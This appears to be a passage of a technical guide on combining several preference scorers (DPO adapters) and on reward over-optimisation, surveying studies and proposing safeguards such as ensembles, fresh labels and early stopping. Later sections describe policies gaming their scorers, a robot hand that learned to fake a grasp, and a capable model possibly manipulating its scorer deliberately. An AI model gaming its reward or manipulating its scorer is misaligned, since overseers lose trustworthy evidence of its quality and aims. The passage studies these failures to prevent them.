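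Li and colleagues also found that MODPO performed poorly on BeaverTails, where the MODPO paper reports strong results. Nearly every method in these studies does best in the paper that introduced it, often against competing methods that the same researchers had to adapt. A more credible result is that plain averaging did worse than the best alternative in every study. Averaging is still a sensible first attempt when the adapters already exist, because it takes almost no extra work.

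### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

Whether a weighted sum can reach every reasonable compromise depends on which policies the developer can choose from. It can if every possible policy is available and only average scores matter. Suppose one policy averages 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and another averages 0 and 1. Tossing a coin to decide which of them responds gives a third policy that averages 0.5 on both. Because such mixtures are always available, the achievable averages form a convex region (one without dents), and every point on its outer edge has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. Points along a straight stretch of the edge can tie, but the KL penalty leaves only one best policy.

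Choosing from a finite set of responses is different:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | λ |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 − λ |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Neither A nor B is better than C on both objectives, so C is a real compromise. But no weighting ever selects C, because either λ or 1 − λ is always at least 0.5. The coin toss beats C on average, with 0.5 on each objective, but every user then receives one of the extremes. If A is a full recipe for a drug, B a flat refusal and C a general account of the dangers, the better average does little to make up for giving some users the recipe and the rest a refusal.

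A trained model lies between these cases. It cannot represent every policy, and averaging two sets of parameters is not the same as tossing a coin between two models, so its achievable scores may have dents that no weighted sum can reach. Li and colleagues address this with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which maximises the worst weighted score:

$$\max\;\min_i\;\lambda_i\,(r_i-z_i)$$

Here z_i is the reference level for objective i. With equal weights and reference levels of 0, A and B each have a worst score of 0, so the rule picks C. In their experiments, weighted sums often pushed the policy towards one extreme, sometimes until training collapsed. Training with this rule remained stable.

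The rule depends on the absolute level of the scores, which is not meaningful for implicit rewards. Adding 0.5 to every helpfulness score for the prompt does not change the order of the weighted sums. But the worst scores become 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.45 for C, so the rule now picks B, the refusal.

### Minimum thresholds

A developer may want to require a minimum level of harmlessness, however helpful a response is. The natural rule is to discard every response whose harmlessness score is too low and pick the most helpful of the rest. This rule can select response C in the example above. If no candidate passes, the system can sample again or refuse.

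Setting a minimum for the policy's average harmlessness is a weaker rule, because some responses can still be very harmful if others are harmless enough to keep the average above the minimum. If the choice of policy is unrestricted, meeting this rule amounts to raising the weight on harmlessness in a weighted sum until the average is high enough.

A threshold on implicit rewards is hard to set because the partition function shifts each prompt's scores by a different amount. For example, two prompts could each have a safe answer with a true harmlessness reward of 0.3 and a harmful answer with a reward of 0, with β = 0.1 and perfect training.

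| | Score of safe answer | Score of harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model answers safely 95% of the time | +0.005 | −0.295 |
| Reference model answers safely 1% of the time | +0.283 | −0.017 |

A threshold of −0.05 rejects the harmful answer to the first prompt but accepts an equally harmful answer to the second. It therefore fails on the prompts where filtering the reference model's answers matters most.

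The gap between safe and harmful answers is 0.3 for both prompts, so the developer can set a threshold relative to another answer to the same prompt. For example, they can score a standard refusal and require each candidate's harmlessness score to be no more than 1.0 below it. Both scores contain the same prompt-dependent shift, so subtracting one from the other removes it. A shortfall of 1.0 means that labellers would call the refusal more harmless 73% of the time. This method works only if refusing is about equally harmless on every prompt, which is doubtful when someone asks for urgent first aid. The scorer must also compare short refusals with long answers accurately. If safe and unsafe labels exist, training a scoring head on them is more direct.

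### Who chooses the weights

A request for 70% harmlessness means little by itself, because the person making it is unlikely to know how the developer scaled the scores. If the developer has labels for overall preference, they can estimate the weights with a logistic regression that predicts which of two responses people preferred from the difference between their scores on each objective. The fitted coefficients also correct for scale. They describe how those labellers traded off the objectives on those prompts, and the method relies on the assumption, which Zhou and colleagues also make, that a weighted sum can represent people's preferences.

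Overlapping objectives complicate the choice. When Zhou and colleagues combined relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, copying passages from the source text improved both accuracy and completeness. Equal weights would have rewarded copying twice, so in a further experiment they replaced completeness with overall preference. Leakage between the labels of different objectives causes similar double counting. A policy trained on the summed scores can also exploit any weakness the scorers share.

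Letting users set the weights makes one system suit more people, but it also lets them turn harmlessness down. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restricting them where necessary. Average scores are not enough for such tests because they can hide drops on individual prompts. In Karouzos and Aletras's results, average harmlessness across the whole test set never fell as its weight rose. But the response to a question about manipulative marketing techniques scored 7.8 for harmlessness with all the weight on helpfulness, 5.8 with equal weights and 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness.

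The developer could reasonably set a minimum for harmlessness and let users choose the weights above it. Users can choose more easily by comparing sample responses at several settings than by picking a percentage.

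## Optimising a model against the scorers

Once the developer has chosen the weights, they use best-of-N sampling or further training to search for responses with a high combined score. A wider search finds better responses at first, but it also finds more responses that the scorers overrate. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls.

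### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Suppose a score is the response's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then scores about 2.5 above the average candidate, but its quality is only about 1.25 above, and the rest of its lead is error. In general, quality's share of the winner's lead is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

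Random errors of this kind make the real gains smaller than the scored gains, but they never turn gains into losses. Losses come from errors that grow as the search moves away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the scorer may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. The search will then favour answers far longer than any that a labeller saw. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs does not reveal this problem, because those pairs resemble the training pairs.

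### The curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-3 models. Human judgements of every response would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs labelled by the large model. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

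Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The rise in the gold score followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.3, to show the shape of the curve.

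| Candidates | KL divergence | d | Rise in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond that point, searching more candidates makes the selected ones worse. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b and led to better gold scores.

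Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling did for the same gain, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The amount of data mattered more than the number of passes through it. Training for four passes gave the same gold score as training for one, while training on four times as many comparisons gave a much better score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. That threshold probably does not apply to current base models, since Razin and colleagues' scoring heads did far better than chance after training on 2,000 pairs.

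The gold model was also a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to be similar to one another. People may therefore disagree with a trained scorer in ways this experiment could not show.

### The same pattern in DPO

The 2023 DPO paper left open how over-optimisation appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss drops to zero once the margin reaches a set size. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

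With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. When a small β let the 6.9-billion-parameter model move far from the reference, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their formula for best-of-N sampling, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The win rates peak and then decline, but the data don't show which of the two formulas is right.

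Length explains only part of the decline. Adding a length correction to the loss did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Implicit rewards followed length more closely in smaller models and in models held near the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. If so, low-rank adapters may do the same, and a developer comparing ranks should also compare how strongly the scores correlate with length.

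For DPO and SLiC, the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate, so the checkpoint that is best at scoring may write poorly.

The paper attributes the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. DPO's loss is lowest when the first two responses remain equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each achieves this loss, but so does a policy that gives both the same tiny probability and the third nearly 100%, even though no labeller has judged the third. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and a search for high scores can easily reach responses outside them.

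### When fixing one bias feeds another

When a policy over-optimises a scorer, correcting the scorer for the exploited feature can redirect the optimisation towards another feature, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They ran four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest one.

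| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also seems to have made the model more confident and less accurate. However, accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

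The mechanism is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models favour confident answers. But shorter answers leave less room for caveats and reasoning, so the penalty could have this effect even if the reward model did not favour confident answers. A training run that rewarded only brevity would help separate the two explanations.

The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out this kind of failure. Its proof keeps the scorer, the correction, the true reward and the test data the same and changes only the reference model. The correction succeeds with one reference model, but with others it improves quality while strengthening another bias, replaces one bias with another, or removes something useful. The test scores are identical in all these cases, even if the tester knows the true reward. The developer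 has to examine what the policy writes before and after the correction to tell them apart.

Published methods rarely meet this standard. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses pooled. Within individual prompts, however, four of the models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had taken. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N sampling, which chooses among responses to the same prompt.

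This suggests that length balancing carries a risk for a set of single-objective scorers. Balanced pairs stop a harmlessness adapter from learning to favour short answers, but it may then rely more on disclaimers or stock refusals. Similarly, if the developer adds a brevity scorer to the weighted sum, the policy may shorten its answers by dropping the qualifications that made them accurate. The accuracy scorer might detect this, provided it does not reward confidence in place of accuracy.

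Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N sampling or a short training run with the corrected scorer, on at least two reference models from different families. The developer should then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy can vary with length. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore also favour sycophancy, although it did not change significantly in the training experiment.

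### Several adapters for one objective

Another proposal is to train several adapters for the same objective and distrust a score when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Here is an example with four adapters:

| | Four scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
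|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Response B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 3.4 | 1.30 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

The average picks response B because one adapter greatly overrates it. The two cautious rules pick response A.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tested the idea on summarisation. Training against the adapters' average score still led to significant over-optimisation. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the adapters eliminated the over-optimisation in runs with four random seeds. The penalty may also have kept the policy away from good but unfamiliar responses.

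*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) reports similar results for best-of-N sampling. With a single reward model, the gold score began to fall at large numbers of candidates. An ensemble and Laplace-LoRA, which estimates the uncertainty of one adapter by treating its weights as a range of plausible values, both did significantly better. Combining the two improved the results further.

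*RewardUQ* compared several such methods, including one that uses DPO. The adapter ensemble had eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own scoring head. The DPO version used one trained model and applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the internal state, just before the output layer. Twenty random dropout patterns gave 20 scores for each response. *RewardUQ* treated a ranking as confident if the plausible ranges of the two responses' scores did not overlap. Its main measure rewarded confident correct rankings and penalised confident mistakes.

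No method was consistently best. Starting from an ordinary Qwen3 model, the adapter ensemble and the DPO version outperformed methods that trained only small heads on frozen internal states. The simpler methods improved greatly when they started from a model already trained as a reward model. Overall, the size and prior training of the starting model mattered more than the choice of method.

The comparison does not show how an ensemble of DPO adapters would perform, because the adapters had scoring heads and the DPO scores came from a single model. *RewardUQ* also tested the uncertainty estimates only on fixed pairs, not on a policy being optimised against the scorer.

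Using eight DPO adapters for each of five objectives would take 41 passes per response, including one through the reference model, instead of 6 with one adapter per objective. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the memory and computation that ensembles need, including LoRA ones, as the reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Dropout before the output layer needs less computation because only that layer has to run 20 times. On Llama 3.1 8B, the total would be about 2.3 ordinary passes per objective.

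Two adapters can rank every response identically but give scores that differ by a constant, and this difference would look like uncertainty if the developer measured disagreement on the raw scores. *RewardUQ* therefore trains each member of an ensemble to keep its scores centred near zero. With DPO adapters, the difference also changes from prompt to prompt, so the developer should subtract each adapter's score for a common response to the same prompt before comparing the adapters.

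### Errors that every adapter shares

The main objection to adapter ensembles is that the adapters are too alike. They share a base model, and usually the training pairs and labellers. If they all overrate the same response, they agree, and the response is treated as safe. Even taking the lowest score helps only if at least one adapter does not overrate the response.

Suppose each adapter's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from causes they all share. Averaging eight adapters reduces the variance to 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65, and no number of adapters can bring it below 0.6. The spread between their scores reflects only the other 0.4, so a search that avoids responses on which the adapters disagree will still find responses that they all overrate.

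It is not known how much of their error real adapters share. *RewardUQ* found that the starting model matters more than the method, which suggests that the shared part could be large. A developer can estimate it by counting the pairs that two adapters both get wrong. If each adapter is wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, they mostly fail together. The labels must be carefully checked for this test, because a mislabelled pair counts as an error for both.

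Training the scorers with different random seeds does little to reduce the errors they share. Using different labellers, training data or base models should help more, but adding a second base model means the scorers no longer all share one, which is what made adapters attractive.

### What better training cannot fix

A scorer that fits its labels perfectly still repeats the labellers' mistakes. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between labels and what people really want as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their experiment could not measure. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the people judging it could not see the difference. Labellers who cannot check a medical claim or run a program have to judge it by how convincing it looks. A policy trained on their labels can improve its score by becoming more convincing,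 and the same labellers will confirm the improvement if asked for more labels.

An objective that nobody labelled has no scorer and therefore no weight in the combined score, so the policy can sacrifice it for the smallest gain elsewhere. With scorers for helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy, for example, nothing directly discourages the policy from revealing a user's private details unless one of those labels covers this. Gao and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which leaving out relevant features can, under certain conditions, cause unlimited losses as optimisation continues. Training a separate scorer for each objective at least makes the list of objectives explicit, which helps people notice what is missing.

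A high score also isn't direct evidence of why a model behaves as it does. The scorer compares a response's text with patterns in past comparisons, so a model that avoids harm in general can write the same text and get the same score as one that has learned what harmless answers look like in this kind of conversation. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training appeared to work on prompts like those used in training, but misaligned behaviour persisted on agentic tasks, where the model acts rather than just answers.

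Gao and colleagues also warn that a capable enough policy might manipulate its scorer deliberately. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and advised against extrapolating their curves to models that can. So although a harmlessness score is reasonable evidence about a response, it is weak evidence about the aims of the model that wrote it.

### Safeguards

*Fresh labels* address the scorer's ignorance of new kinds of response. The developer optimises the policy for a while, has people compare its latest responses, retrains the scorers and continues. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total rise is

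$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the gain from the fresh labels. With b = 0.3 and d = 5, two rounds add 1.04 to the gold score, four add 2.08 and eight add 3.12, so each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount. This result is derived rather than measured, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. The fresh labels also leave the random errors in the a term unchanged.

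Each objective needs its own fresh labels, ideally on the responses that ranked highest under the current scores. If people disagree with those responses' harmlessness scores but agree with their helpfulness scores, most of the labelling budget should go to harmlessness.

*A second scorer of a different type* can help detect when a policy is exploiting the first. If the first is a DPO adapter, the second could be a prompted judge, or a scoring head trained on another base model with other people's labels. The developer should leave the second score out of the reward, because a policy can learn to exploit any score it trains on. If the optimised score rises from one checkpoint to the next while the second score falls, the developer should pause training and read the responses. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. Razin and colleagues found that scoring heads and implicit rewards do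 well on different kinds of unfamiliar data, so their errors should overlap less than those of two similar adapters. But both may still miss flaws that labellers tend to miss.

*Early stopping* has the most direct support. In Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments, the best model had often trained on only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning worked much like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

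The developer has to judge what the model writes to decide when to stop training, because neither the training loss nor ranking accuracy shows this. The average score of the chosen responses is also hard to interpret. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the win rate improved at first as that score fell, then got worse as it fell further. A quarter of the epoch is about 313 steps in the harmlessness run specified earlier, so if the adapter will also generate text, the developer should compare samples from the checkpoints at steps 125, 250 and 375 as well as later ones.

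For best-of-N sampling, early stopping means limiting the number of candidates. The developer can generate 64 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, find the highest-scoring response among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64, and ask people to compare the winners. If people like the winners from 16 as much as those from 64, the extra 48 candidates add computation and risk for no benefit.
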